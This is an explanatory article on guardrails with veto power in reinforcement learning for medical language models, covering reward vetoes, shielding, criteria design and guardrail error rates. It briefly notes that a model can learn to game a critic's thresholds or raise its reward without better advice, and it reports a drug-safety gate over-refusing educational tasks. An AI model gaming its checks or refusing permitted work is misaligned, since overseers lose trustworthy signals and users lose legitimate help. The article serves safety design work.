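# Guardrails with veto power in reinforcement learning for medical language models

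## What a guardrail with veto power is and where it acts

A guardrail is a component, separate from a language model, that checks the model's outputs against safety criteria. It has veto power when no score on any other quality can outweigh its decision. This is especially useful in medicine, where an answer can be clear, kind and mostly accurate and still injure the person who follows it. For example, a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether ibuprofen is fine for knee pain and get a friendly yes, with the usual dose and advice to take it with food. But ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets less able to form clots, so combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A scheme that adds up scores for clarity, tone and completeness could still rate this answer highly. A guardrail with veto power would flag the answer as dangerous and override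 those scores.

A check has a veto if it can block an action on its own, which can't be judged from the form of the scoring formula alone. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, gives an example in which three checks each return a score from 0 to 1, and the system admits an action if the scores add up to at least 2.5. Any check can block the action by returning zero, because the other two can then add up to at most 2. An earlier draft of the paper claimed that sums of this kind always destroy a veto, but an independent reviewer refuted this. If the threshold is lowered to 1.5, no check has a veto, because two perfect scores are enough to pass. Even at 2.5, a check is certain to block an action only if it scores below 0.5, so an action with a safety score of 0.5 passes if the other two scores are perfect. A reviewer can therefore test a formula by working out the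 highest total possible for an answer that fails on safety, and whether that total is enough to pass.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model in this role is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

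Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one widely used version. The training program draws a prompt, here the warfarin question. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to it, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. A judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, or a set of fixed rules then gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The program turns each reward into an advantage:

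$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how far an answer scored above or below its group's average, in standard deviations. Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the wording of answers with a negative one less likely. Then it draws the next prompt. The group average replaces the separate network that other methods need for their baseline, which saves a lot of memory, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*.

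The model learns in this loop only through the rewards. Ma and colleagues' composite reward for medical reasoning is a weighted sum of scores for accuracy, logic and grounding in the image, with no separate term for harm. The table below shows what a veto changes for a group of four answers to the warfarin question. The rewards are invented for illustration, and the veto sets the reward of a dangerous answer to −1.

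| Sampled answer | Reward without veto | Advantage without veto | Reward with veto | Advantage with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm yes, with dosing advice | 0.8 | +1.26 | −1.0 | −1.71 |
| No, with the bleeding risk explained and a safer option to discuss | 0.7 | +0.63 | 0.7 | +0.82 |
| "Ask your doctor" and nothing more | 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.5 | +0.52 |
| Curt no, without a reason | 0.4 | −1.26 | 0.4 | +0.37 |

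The veto changes the answer that could put the patient in hospital from the one the update encourages most to the one it discourages most. In GRPO, vetoing one answer also changes the updates for all the others, because each answer is compared with the group average. In the bottom rows, the vetoed answer lowers that average to 0.15, so the curt no, which the update discouraged before, is now better than average and becomes more likely.

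### What each veto leaves undone

A guardrail can veto an answer during training or after deployment. A training veto overrides the reward for a sampled answer, or the learning signal computed from that reward. This changes the model's weights and so the probability of similar answers in future. A release veto stops the deployed model's draft answer from reaching the patient who asked, without changing any weights.

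If a developer relies only on the training veto, the updates make the warm yes and similar answers less likely, but not impossible. The updates act directly only on prompts in the training set. A patient who types "on coumadin, knee is killing me, advil ok?" is asking the same question with brand names, in a style that the training set may have lacked. If the model says yes, the answer reaches her unchecked because the guardrail ran only during training.

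A developer with only the release veto has the opposite problem. The guardrail blocks the warm but dangerous "yes" before the patient reads it, but the model stays the same, so its draft for the next patient with the same question is just as likely to be dangerous. The rate of dangerous drafts never falls, and the guardrail has to be right every time. Even a correct block leaves someone with a sore knee and no answer, unless the developer has arranged a replacement.

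### Shielding, and where the likeness ends

The idea of a safety layer that overrules a learner is older than medical chatbots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought it into reinforcement learning for controllers, such as those of vehicles and machines. They build the shield from a coarse model of how the environment can behave and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules like "the tank never overflows". An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does next. The shield then forbids the actions that could lead out of that set of states, and no others.

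One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second may flow in and possibly nothing flows out. To intervene while a safe choice still exists, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by letting safe actions through and replacing each unsafe one with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways for the learner to treat an action that the shield replaced. The first is to penalize the unsafe action, but they point out that this does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The second is to give the unsafe action the reward that the substitute earned. Training then does not discourage the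 unsafe action, which makes the shield even more necessary afterwards. A penalty in training therefore does not make the run-time check redundant, even in a setting much simpler than medicine.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, carried the idea over to a medical language model. They train a "doctor" model with GRPO to question patients whom another language model plays, and a component named the Consultation Evaluator scores each of the doctor's turns on eight dimensions, from safety to empathy. When the safety score falls below a threshold, a fixed penalty replaces the weighted sum of all eight. Their reason is that in a weighted sum good marks elsewhere can average out a catastrophic error. They describe this veto as "conceptually aligned" with shielding and cite Alshiekh and colleagues for it. (The formula that they print for GRPO contrasts one preferred answer with a set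 of rejected ones, and a reader who wants the group-relative advantage will not find it there.)

A reward veto resembles a shield in its power to override, but in little else. A shield intervenes before an action takes effect, while the Consultation Evaluator scores a turn that the doctor model has already produced. In the warfarin example, a shield would block the answer "yes", whereas a reward veto would let it through and then penalize it. Letting it through does no harm in a simulation, where the patient is software. Alshiekh and colleagues list as one difference from earlier work that their shield need not change the reward, which is the only thing a reward veto acts on.

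Shields and medical guardrails also differ in what they can guarantee. A shield's decisions follow from a specification and a model of the environment, and they are provably correct if that model is correct. Nine years of tooling have made shields easier to compute, but the guarantee still depends on the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates its workflow in small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava and the software derives a formal model of the grid before training begins. Nobody has a comparable model of what patients do with advice, or a temporal-logic formula for "dangerous answer", so a medical guardrail has to rely on rules and learned judgements, which can be wrong.

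Of the two vetoes, the release veto is more like a shield. A shield placed after the learner works on a finished, unchanging policy that needs no information about the shield, and a guardrail that screens a deployed model's drafts works the same way. But the guardrail lacks the shield's proof of safety, and it has no ready supply of safe substitutes. A valve controller can always pick another setting, but when a guardrail blocks a medical answer, someone has to supply a replacement.

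### A separate check in a diabetes adviser

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) is a textbook built around a complete system, the Guardian Angel System, which advises people with diabetes. The system runs on simulated glucose readings, so it can show how to arrange the components but offers no evidence about patients.

A Monitor watches the glucose readings and flags anomalies. An Advisor drafts a recommendation with the help of clinical guidelines that it retrieves from a small library. A Safety Critic scores the draft from 0 to 1 and approves it at 0.7 or above. After a rejection the system tries again, at most twice, and then escalates. A Caregiver Notifier sends alerts to family members, nurses or emergency services, and a Supervisor decides which component runs next. (The Safety Critic is a guardrail. It has nothing to do with the "critic" of reinforcement-learning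 textbooks, a network that predicts rewards.)

The prototype's Safety Critic uses rules to reject recommendations that suggest dangerous insulin doses or dismiss a critical glucose reading. It can block only what those rules cover, so it might well let through a warm yes to the warfarin question, since that answer mentions neither insulin nor glucose.

Roitman gives two main reasons for a separate check. First, glucose below 54 mg/dL can cause seizures or death, so every recommendation has to meet hard clinical constraints before it reaches the patient. Second, training pushes a model to raise its reward, even in ways that don't improve its advice, and a check for specific dangerous patterns is supposed to resist this better than a single overall score.

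Two other designs also separate roles to control who may authorise an action. In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a planner proposes a step, a deterministic policy engine checks consent, role, data quality and approval, and an execution manager carries the step out. A badly calibrated planner therefore cannot authorise its own proposals, and a developer can replace the model behind it without rewriting the rules. All these roles may run around the same foundation model, so the separation lies in their authority to approve actions. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical coordination, goes further and keeps its critic out of the training loop of the agent it supervises. The critic judges proposals against fixed, versioned rules. This design is intended to prevent the critic from drifting towards approving unsafe actions and the agent from learning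 to game the critic's thresholds.

In the Guardian Angel System, Roitman instead uses the Safety Critic's score as the reward for training the Advisor, so the same component screens recommendations and trains the model that writes them. This reward has no cutoff at 0.7, so it is not quite a training veto. The Safety Critic rejects a draft that scores 0.69 and lets one that scores 0.71 through to the patient, but the two earn almost the same reward in training. Using the score this way also turns the check back into a single score, contrary to the earlier argument about specific patterns. Roitman also compares the retries to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, but the comparison is loose because a retry may improve one recommendation without changing the Advisor's weights.

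A guardrail used both in training and at release misses the same kinds of dangerous answers both times. Suppose a model drafts 100 dangerous answers per 1,000 warfarin questions, and the guardrail catches 95 but misses 5 because of how they are worded. A training veto from this guardrail might cut the 95 to 10, but it would not discourage the other 5, which would still earn good rewards. At release, the same guardrail would block the 10, and the 5 would reach patients just as they did before training. Training would still help, since 85 more people could get a usable answer instead of a block. But the number of people harmed would fall only if the release check made different mistakes from the training check.

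## Deciding what the guardrail may block

"Do no harm" is too vague for a guardrail to apply. Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding in a few people who take it as the packet directs, so a guardrail that vetoed every answer carrying some risk would veto most medical advice. The developer has to replace the principle with conditions that a judge can mark as met or not met after reading the conversation. A usable condition specifies what the model did, the circumstances that made it dangerous, and how serious the likely harm must be.

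Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, wrote four conditions of this kind for dementia care. Their method, T²-GRPO, is a variant of GRPO that trains a caregiver model in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated patient. The patient is mistaken about something, such as whether she has taken her pills, and the caregiver has a task to complete, such as getting her to take them. After each conversation, a judge looks for four violations:

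| Violation | What the caregiver did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe endorsement | Agreed with a plan or belief that could cause physical or medication harm if the patient acted on it | The patient has taken her pills and wants another, and the caregiver says "alright, go ahead" |
| Unsafe caregiver-initiated action | Proposed, ordered or threatened something harmful | Suggesting that the patient skip a required medicine to make life easier |
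| Unsafe permission | Granted a request that the caregiver knew, or should have known, was unsafe | Saying yes to "can I take this whole bottle?" |
| Coercion with patient escalation | Threatened, demeaned or dismissed a patient already in moderate or severe distress | Mocking a sobbing patient with "stop being a baby" |

A single yes from the judge vetoes the conversation. The judge is instructed to answer yes only for "serious violations, not minor imperfections" and only with clear evidence, so a caregiver who is merely awkward or useless passes.

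Some of the examples depend on facts that may be missing from the judge's prompt, which contains only the transcript. In one, the caregiver lets a patient with "documented" fall risk walk to the shop alone. If nobody mentions her falls in the conversation, the judge can't detect that agreeing was dangerous. A developer who writes "should have known" into a condition also has to include the patient's record in the prompt, which for the warfarin question means the medication list.

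### One list, or criteria for each question

A fixed list like this is short enough for clinicians to debate every word. It suits Song and colleagues' narrow setting, which has five care tasks and five kinds of mistaken belief. In a general medical assistant, a ban on "unsafe endorsement" would require the judge to determine on its own that ibuprofen is dangerous for someone on warfarin.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang et al., 2026) instead gives each of its 51,990 medical questions a separate rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. Every rubric has weighted criteria such as accuracy and completeness, bonus criteria such as empathy, and veto criteria. A language model drafts the rubrics from expert instructions and worked examples. In each round, medical professionals correct 500 drafts, and the corrected versions become examples for the next round. The medical professionals therefore influence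 all the rubrics but correct only some of them. In an expert evaluation, 96.4% of the rubrics passed. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, experts would reject the rubrics for nearly 1,900 questions, though not necessarily because of the veto criteria.

A faulty veto can block a good answer. In one case, a user wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer" and asked what to expect after an 83-year-old aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. The draft criterion vetoed any answer that broke the doctor persona by admitting to being an AI, so it blocked a sympathetic, well-reasoned answer for being honest. The experts changed the veto to block answers that impersonate a doctor and made professional tone an ordinary scored criterion.

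A veto is also easy to reverse by accident. In ProMedical, "Adheres" is a good mark on an ordinary criterion, but on a veto criterion it means the answer committed the error. Song and colleagues ask the judge whether a violation occurred, which avoids this confusion.

Question-specific criteria also require experts to agree on what a good answer is, and Geng and colleagues concede that their approach is less applicable where guidelines are ambiguous. A sensible compromise is to use a short fixed list for every question and add criteria only where the danger lies in a specific fact, such as a drug interaction. Clinicians would review the fixed list in full, because a mistake in it affects every question rather than just one.

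### Which faults deserve a veto

Lai and colleagues, whose "doctor" model questions simulated patients, veto poor reasoning and medical inaccuracy as well as unsafe advice. A turn that scores below the failure threshold for reasoning or accuracy incurs a fixed penalty, somewhat smaller than the one for safety. A good argument for the wider veto is that a wrong dose is both a factual error and a danger.

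Many factual errors endanger nobody, and in dementia care a false statement can even be good practice. Song and colleagues give their caregiver model ten communication techniques, including therapeutic fibbing, which means softening a fact to calm a patient in acute distress. A separate score penalizes the model for affirming a false belief unless the patient is severely distressed and the fib creates no safety risk. A veto on every inaccuracy would forbid the technique. A developer who wants the veto to cover accuracy should limit it to errors that could lead the patient to do something dangerous or delay something urgent.

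The condition must also specify how serious a fault has to be to trigger a veto. Lai and colleagues separate a failure from a merely poor turn with a threshold on the safety score, which they describe in one line as penalizing harmful advice or unsafe recommendations. Two judges who agree about what is wrong with an answer could still score it on opposite sides of that threshold.

Song and colleagues describe the severity in words, which helps most when the words refer to concrete acts. Two judges applied the four conditions to the same 2,000 conversations and disagreed on 47, mostly over whether firm redirection amounted to coercion. None of the disagreements involved physical endangerment or explicit abuse.

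Geng and colleagues let their judge return a middle verdict, "Partially Adheres", but do not define what it means for a veto. In one of their published cases, a user with eye pain and a history of acute glaucoma asks for help. One answer suggests using pressure-lowering eye drops at home if a doctor has prescribed them, and it is rated "Borderline" on the veto. A guardrail must either block that answer or let it through, so the specification needs a rule for doubtful cases.

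Some of the vetoes concern faults that do no direct harm. In one case, a man asks about his pregnant wife's screening results, and the guardrail vetoes an answer that interprets them correctly but claims "15+ years" of experience with such reports. In another, a woman has severe abdominal pain and raised pancreatic enzymes. The guardrail allows an answer saying she "most likely" has acute pancreatitis, but vetoes one saying the enzymes "confirm the diagnosis" because it counts as unauthorized diagnosis.

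The veto on claiming years of practice is easier to defend than the veto on overconfidence. A language model's claim to have such experience is always false, a judge can spot it easily, and a patient who believes it has less reason to check the advice. The overconfidence veto depends on judging degrees of confidence, and it gives an overconfident phrase the same penalty as a lethal dose. A weighted criterion could penalize the phrase without overriding everything else.

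### One turn or the whole conversation

Lai and colleagues judge every turn in the context of the dialogue, while Song and colleagues give one verdict on the finished conversation. A judge who reads the whole transcript can catch failures that exist only at the end. Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen and the model's reply is a question about what else she takes. That reply doesn't need a warning yet. If she then mentions warfarin and the conversation ends without a warning, the missing warning is a failure.

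Corrections cause the opposite problem. A caregiver model might say "alright, go ahead" to a second dose and take it back a turn later. A judge could reasonably pass that conversation in a simulation, but a real patient may have swallowed the pill before the correction, so a release veto has to decide on each message before the patient reads it. A developer who wants to use a whole-conversation specification at release therefore has to rewrite it for single messages. The condition for the second dose would become "this message agrees to an unsafe plan", regardless of what the model might say next.

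### Harm by omission

The patient on warfarin might ask about her knee and add that her stools have been black since yesterday, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. An answer that recommends gentle exercises and a cold pack but ignores the stools could lead to her death, because she needs to go to hospital. No list of forbidden statements would catch this omission, since everything the answer does say may be true and allowed.

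The four violations in T²-GRPO cover part of this problem, because Song and colleagues count tacit agreement as endorsement if the caregiver fails to redirect or correct the patient. But this applies only when there is a plan or belief to agree with. If a patient mentions chest pain and the caregiver keeps coaxing her towards lunch, none of the four clearly applies.

Under the other two specifications, most omissions lower the score but do not trigger the veto. Lai and colleagues score completeness and how well the model's questions assess urgency, but those scores count only toward the weighted sum. In one of Geng and colleagues' cases, a medical student with recurrent suicidal thoughts asks what to do. Naming crisis hotlines is a completeness criterion with a weight of 0.15, and the answer passes the veto because it does not encourage self-harm. An answer that offered only sympathy would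 lose points but would pass the veto for the same reason.

A developer can let the guardrail veto an answer for leaving something out by writing a rule that states what the answer must include and when. For example, if the user takes a blood thinner and reports black stools, vomiting blood or a blow to the head, the answer must tell them to get emergency care now. The judge answers two yes-or-no questions, first whether the conversation meets the condition and then whether the answer gives the required instruction.

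Triggers are difficult to choose. If "stomach ache" were one, the guardrail would veto sensible advice about indigestion. Vetoing an acceptable answer like this is called a false block, and training against it would also teach the model to send everyone with a stomach ache to hospital. Clinicians should therefore limit the triggers to signs that nearly always call for urgent care. Judges can also wrongly decide that an answer leaves something out. In the case of the suicidal student, the published scoring marks the answer down for omitting a national helpline that the answer names. That mistake takes off a few points under a weighted criterion, but it would have blocked the answer under a veto.

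### Limiting where the veto applies

A correct rule can still do damage if it applies to the wrong tasks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system in which several language-model components handle a clinician's request in sequence. One step is a drug-safety gate, which compares the drugs in a writing task with the patient's condition. Suppose a clinician asks for a translation of a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe when the diarrhoea comes with fever, so the gate either refuses the task or adds a warning in the leaflet's language. The gate works from a short list of dangerous combinations, such as isotretinoin in pregnancy and anti-inflammatory painkillers with gastrointestinal bleeding. (The pairs that they name do not include warfarin with ibuprofen.)

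During development, they widened the gate from writing tasks to every type of task. The system's score on 50 cases from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' questions, then fell by 13.8 percentage points. The system had begun to refuse educational tasks and tasks that countered misinformation because these mentioned drugs. To fix this, they added a clause that limits the gate to prescriptive output, such as a translated prescription or a discharge handout. The clause explicitly exempts discussion, such as talking points for a conversation with a colleague who thinks vaccines cause autism.

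Fifty cases are too few to tell how large the damage was. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the standard error of a score on the full benchmark of 525 cases at about 2.3 points. Standard errors grow as the sample shrinks, in proportion to the square root of its size, so for 50 cases the figure is roughly

$$2.3 \times \sqrt{525/50} \approx 7.5 \text{ points.}$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 50 is about 10.5 points. A 95% interval around the 13.8-point drop would run from a loss of about 34 points to a gain of about 7. If both versions answered the same 50 cases, the interval would be narrower, because differences in difficulty between cases would largely cancel out.

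The drop also measures the change in average answer quality, not how many dangerous answers the wider gate stopped. It is equivalent to about seven of the 50 answers going from full marks to zero. The pattern of refusals is better evidence for the scope clause, because a reviewer can read each refusal and see whether the task was dangerous.

A patient-facing guardrail needs a different boundary. A patient may ask a general question, such as "can people on warfarin take ibuprofen?", and then act on the answer. The guardrail's scope should therefore depend on whether the patient could follow the answer as advice, even if the question is general.

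### A criterion for the warfarin question

A first draft of the criterion, for a clinician to correct, might read:

> Veto the answer if the conversation or the medication list shows that the patient takes warfarin under any name, and the answer says the patient may take ibuprofen or another oral anti-inflammatory painkiller, gives a dose of one for the patient to take, or does not object to the patient's stated plan to take one. Veto it even if it also advises the patient to mention the painkiller to a doctor later. Do not veto if the clinician who manages the warfarin has approved the combination, or if the answer names the painkiller only to explain it or warn against it.

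The guardrail must block this answer:

> "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee. Take 400 mg with food, up to three times a day, and mention it to your doctor at your next visit."

It must not block this one:

> "Ibuprofen, 400 mg with food, is fine for most people with a sore knee, but don't take it while you're on warfarin. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist today whether paracetamol would suit you."

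Both answers name the drug and a dose and say ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee, so a filter that searched for those words would block the safe answer along with the dangerous one. A reply that only says "ask your doctor" also passes when the patient has only asked a question. It is a poor answer, but the weighted criteria can lower its score. If she had written that she was about to take two ibuprofen, the guardrail would have to block that reply because it doesn't advise her against taking them.

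## Building the check and measuring its errors

To apply the warfarin criterion, a program can look up whether the patient takes warfarin in her medication list, but telling whether an answer recommends ibuprofen or warns against it requires interpreting the text. A developer can build the check from rules in code, a model trained to recognise dangerous answers, a general-purpose language model that judges answers from instructions, or a checker that also consults medical sources. Code is the cheapest and most predictable option, so it makes sense to find out first how much it can do.

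### What rules in code can decide

A rule written in code can reject a dose above a limit or look up two drugs in an interaction table, and it always gives the same result for the same input. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such rules symbolic guardrails and study them for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. They found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 safety and security requirements (74%) in three benchmarks, mostly with simple checks on the values in a tool call.

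The share of requirements that code could enforce was lowest in medicine, at 34 of 57, or 60%. The medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests an assistant that looks up electronic medical records and orders medication. It had no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues generated the requirements with language models, without a clinician's judgement. A hospital's own requirements could give quite a different figure.

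Hong and colleagues wrote code for 23 of the 34 requirements and ran an assistant based on GPT-5 on 300 tasks. With the requirements only in its prompt, the assistant violated at least one of the 23 in 23% of the tasks. It did so in 62% of 50 further tasks in which a simulated user tried to provoke a violation. With the code switched on, both rates fell to zero. This was guaranteed, because the same code detects violations and blocks them, so it doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. The effect on usefulness was not guaranteed, and the assistant completed 67% of the original tasks with the rules and 59% without. A version with cruder tools and no rules completed 64%, too close to 67% to count as a difference. When a rule blocked a call, the assistant got an error message explaining why, and they think this helped it find a safe alternative.

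The researchers did not code ten of the 34 requirements because they had no expert to supply the medical knowledge needed, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The experiment therefore left out the rules that most resemble a dose limit. It also tested only tool calls, which list the drug and the dose in separate labelled fields. Answers to patients are in prose, so the system must convert a phrase like "two of the 200s, three times a day" into 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day before code can check it, and that conversion can go wrong.

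Code could not enforce requirements about tone or invented facts, or requirements that depend on common sense. A developer can sometimes replace one of these with a cruder requirement that code can check. In Hong and colleagues' example, an airline agent should offer compensation only on explicit request, and the code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". For the warfarin question, the code could look for drafts that name an anti-inflammatory painkiller, by generic or brand name, when the medication list includes warfarin, and send them to a check that can tell a recommendation from a warning. The code would still miss "take whatever you normally take for your knee", because that sentence doesn't name a drug.

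### Checks that read the answer

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a verdict or a danger score. A prompted judge needs no such training. It reads the criterion, the conversation and the answer, then returns a verdict. A developer can change the judge's criterion by editing its instructions, but changing a classifier's criterion usually requires new examples and more training.

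Either kind of guardrail can fail by ignoring the patient's details. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure. Each case pairs a prescription with a 20-field patient profile that includes age, kidney function, allergies and current medication. The guardrail has to classify the prescription as safe or unsafe and mark which of 17 risks apply. A language model wrote the 5,001 cases, which cover 87 drugs, from two drug references. About half of the safe cases are near misses, in which the patient has a worrying condition that does not rule out the drug. Without these cases, a guardrail could score well by flagging everyone who is ill.

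Khosravi and colleagues trained a dozen open models on these cases. Most made the fewest errors when they had to write down the evidence for each of the 17 risks before deciding on it. In a control experiment on one small model, putting the same checklist in the prompt did not reduce false alarms. When they blanked the patient profiles, that model still caught nearly every unsafe prescription, but the share of safe ones it flagged rose from 17% to 56%. A guardrail without the medication list would similarly flag more safe answers about ibuprofen.

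Some errors are hard to detect even with the full record, because they concern the source behind an answer. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), by the LingSante MedGuard Team, gives the example of an answer that recommends a statin and cites a US guideline. The guideline excludes patients with LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL, and this patient's is 195. The statin may still be right for this patient, but the guideline doesn't support it. To catch this error, a checker has to find the guideline and check whether it covers the patient.

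In outline, LingSante MedGuard gathers relevant sources, checks whether they are credible and apply to the case, and then returns "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a reason. The team trained it on the outputs of a general medical guardrail and six specialist models, for tasks such as checking calculations, searching for evidence and locating the faulty sentence. In a second stage, these models gave feedback on LingSante MedGuard's own outputs. The finished guardrail is a single model that runs without the other seven.

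Under its labeling rules, the correct label is also "Unsafe" when missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern open. This default is cautious, but a developer who gives such a guardrail a veto should expect it to block some sound answers because the patient's record is incomplete.

### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how often a guardrail misses dangerous answers and blocks acceptable ones:

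$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{dangerous answers caught}}{\text{all dangerous answers}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable answers blocked}}{\text{all acceptable answers}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous answers caught}}{\text{all answers blocked}}$$

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall". In an invented example, a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous, and the guardrail has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

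| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The guardrail stops 90 dangerous answers and misses 10. It also blocks 297 acceptable ones, so only 90 of its 387 vetoes are correct, a precision of 23%. It still classifies about 97% of all answers correctly, but a guardrail that never blocked anything would classify 99% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when dangerous answers are rare.

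A guardrail's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common dangerous answers are, so it doesn't carry over from a benchmark to a clinic. Khosravi and colleagues' most accurate guardrail caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7.2% of safe ones. Their test set has 379 unsafe cases and 350 safe ones, so about 94% of its flags were right. If the same two rates held where one answer in 100 was dangerous, the guardrail would catch 96 dangerous answers in 10,000 and block 713 acceptable ones, a precision of 12%.

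A report also has to make clear what counts as a positive. Geng and colleagues built ProMedical, a dataset that gives every question its own criteria, and used GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge to label answers. The judge agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. They classify 64% of its errors as false positives, which they define as acceptable answers that the judge flagged. But they blame these errors largely on permissive criteria and conclude that the judge was too lenient, whereas flagging acceptable answers would mean it was too strict. A developer can't tell from this whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient.

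### What trained guardrails achieve

Khosravi and colleagues' results show why measuring a guardrail's errors takes at least two numbers. The table gives some of their results on the 729 test cases.

| Guardrail | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-7B, as released | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B, as released | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model, untrained for this task | 83.2% | 15.0% |
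| Qwen3-14B, trained to write its own check of each risk | 96.0% | 7.2% |

The two Llama Guard models are general content filters. One flagged almost nothing and the other flagged almost everything, and neither is useful for checking prescriptions without further training.

The trained models did much worse on real patient data. Khosravi and colleagues tested them on adverse-event reports, a national health survey and hospital admissions, using fixed clinical rules to label the cases. The models flagged between 71% and 98% of the cases labeled safe. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because the labels are noisy, and they suspect that simple synthetic profiles taught the models to equate detail with risk. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3 model flagged only 38% to 59% of the same safe cases before training. The 7.2% is therefore best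 read as a result on tidy, machine-written records.

The headline result for LingSante MedGuard is harder to use. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives mean F1 scores of 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4% for versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. (The team's benchmark, LingSante MedGuardBench, has 11 parts covering safety, compliance and ethics, and is unrelated to Khosravi and colleagues' MedGuardBench.) F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

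$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

F1 gives sensitivity and precision equal weight. A guardrail with 96% sensitivity and 80% precision has an F1 of about 87%, and so does one with 80% sensitivity and 96% precision, but the first misses 4 dangerous answers in 100 and the second misses 20. The mean F1 also includes compliance and ethics, so it could hide a weak result on physical harm.

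### Choosing the safer answer and catching the dangerous one

Geng and colleagues trained a reward model, a model that returns a score instead of a verdict, to apply their criteria one at a time. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question $x$, in which answer $y_w$ meets criterion $c$ better than answer $y_l$. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the right order:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(x, c, y_w) - r(x, c, y_l)\big)$$

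Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question would change nothing. The model therefore learns to rank answers, but not the score at which an answer becomes dangerous. That score could even differ from one question to the next.

On 230 test pairs that compare answers on safety, the reward model chose the safer answer 87.39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5, as a prompted judge, scored 77.39%, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.00%.

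These figures measure how often the reward model ranks the safer answer in a pair higher, not the share of dangerous answers it catches. Suppose it scores the warm yes to the warfarin question 0.1 and a bare "ask your doctor" 0.6, and the guardrail vetoes anything below 0. The model has ranked the pair correctly, but the warm yes still reaches the patient. Likewise, if both answers in a pair are dangerous, ranking the safer one higher doesn't mean that either is caught.

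Geng and colleagues therefore also set thresholds on the scores and tested the model as a detector of veto violations:

| Check | Safer answer chosen | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model, built on Qwen3-8B | 87.39% | 86.80% | 91.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 80.00% | 76.28% | 81.50% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 77.39% | 73.85% | 79.24% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 65.64% | 63.80% | 66.40% |

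The reward model missed about 13 violations in 100, and GPT-5 missed about 26. The comparison with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, is good evidence that training on separate criteria helps. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair because the same procedure produced the training and test criteria, so the reward model had already seen thousands of vetoes in the same style. Geng and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, so a developer can't work out how many acceptable answers the model would block in use.

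### Moving the threshold

If a check returns a danger score, the developer decides how high the score must be to trigger a veto. The table continues the invented example of 10,000 answers, 100 of them dangerous.

| Veto at a danger score of | Dangerous answers caught | Dangerous answers missed | Acceptable answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 75 | 25 | 99 | 43% |
| 0.5 or more | 90 | 10 | 297 | 23% |
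| 0.3 or more | 97 | 3 | 990 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more dangerous answers and blocks 198 more acceptable ones, or about 13 for each dangerous answer caught. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches only 7 more and blocks 99 acceptable answers for each. Clinicians can use these ratios to discuss whether a lower threshold is worthwhile. They might well accept blocking 99 good answers to prevent one fatal overdose, but probably not to prevent one upset stomach, so a guardrail that scores different harms separately should have a threshold for each.

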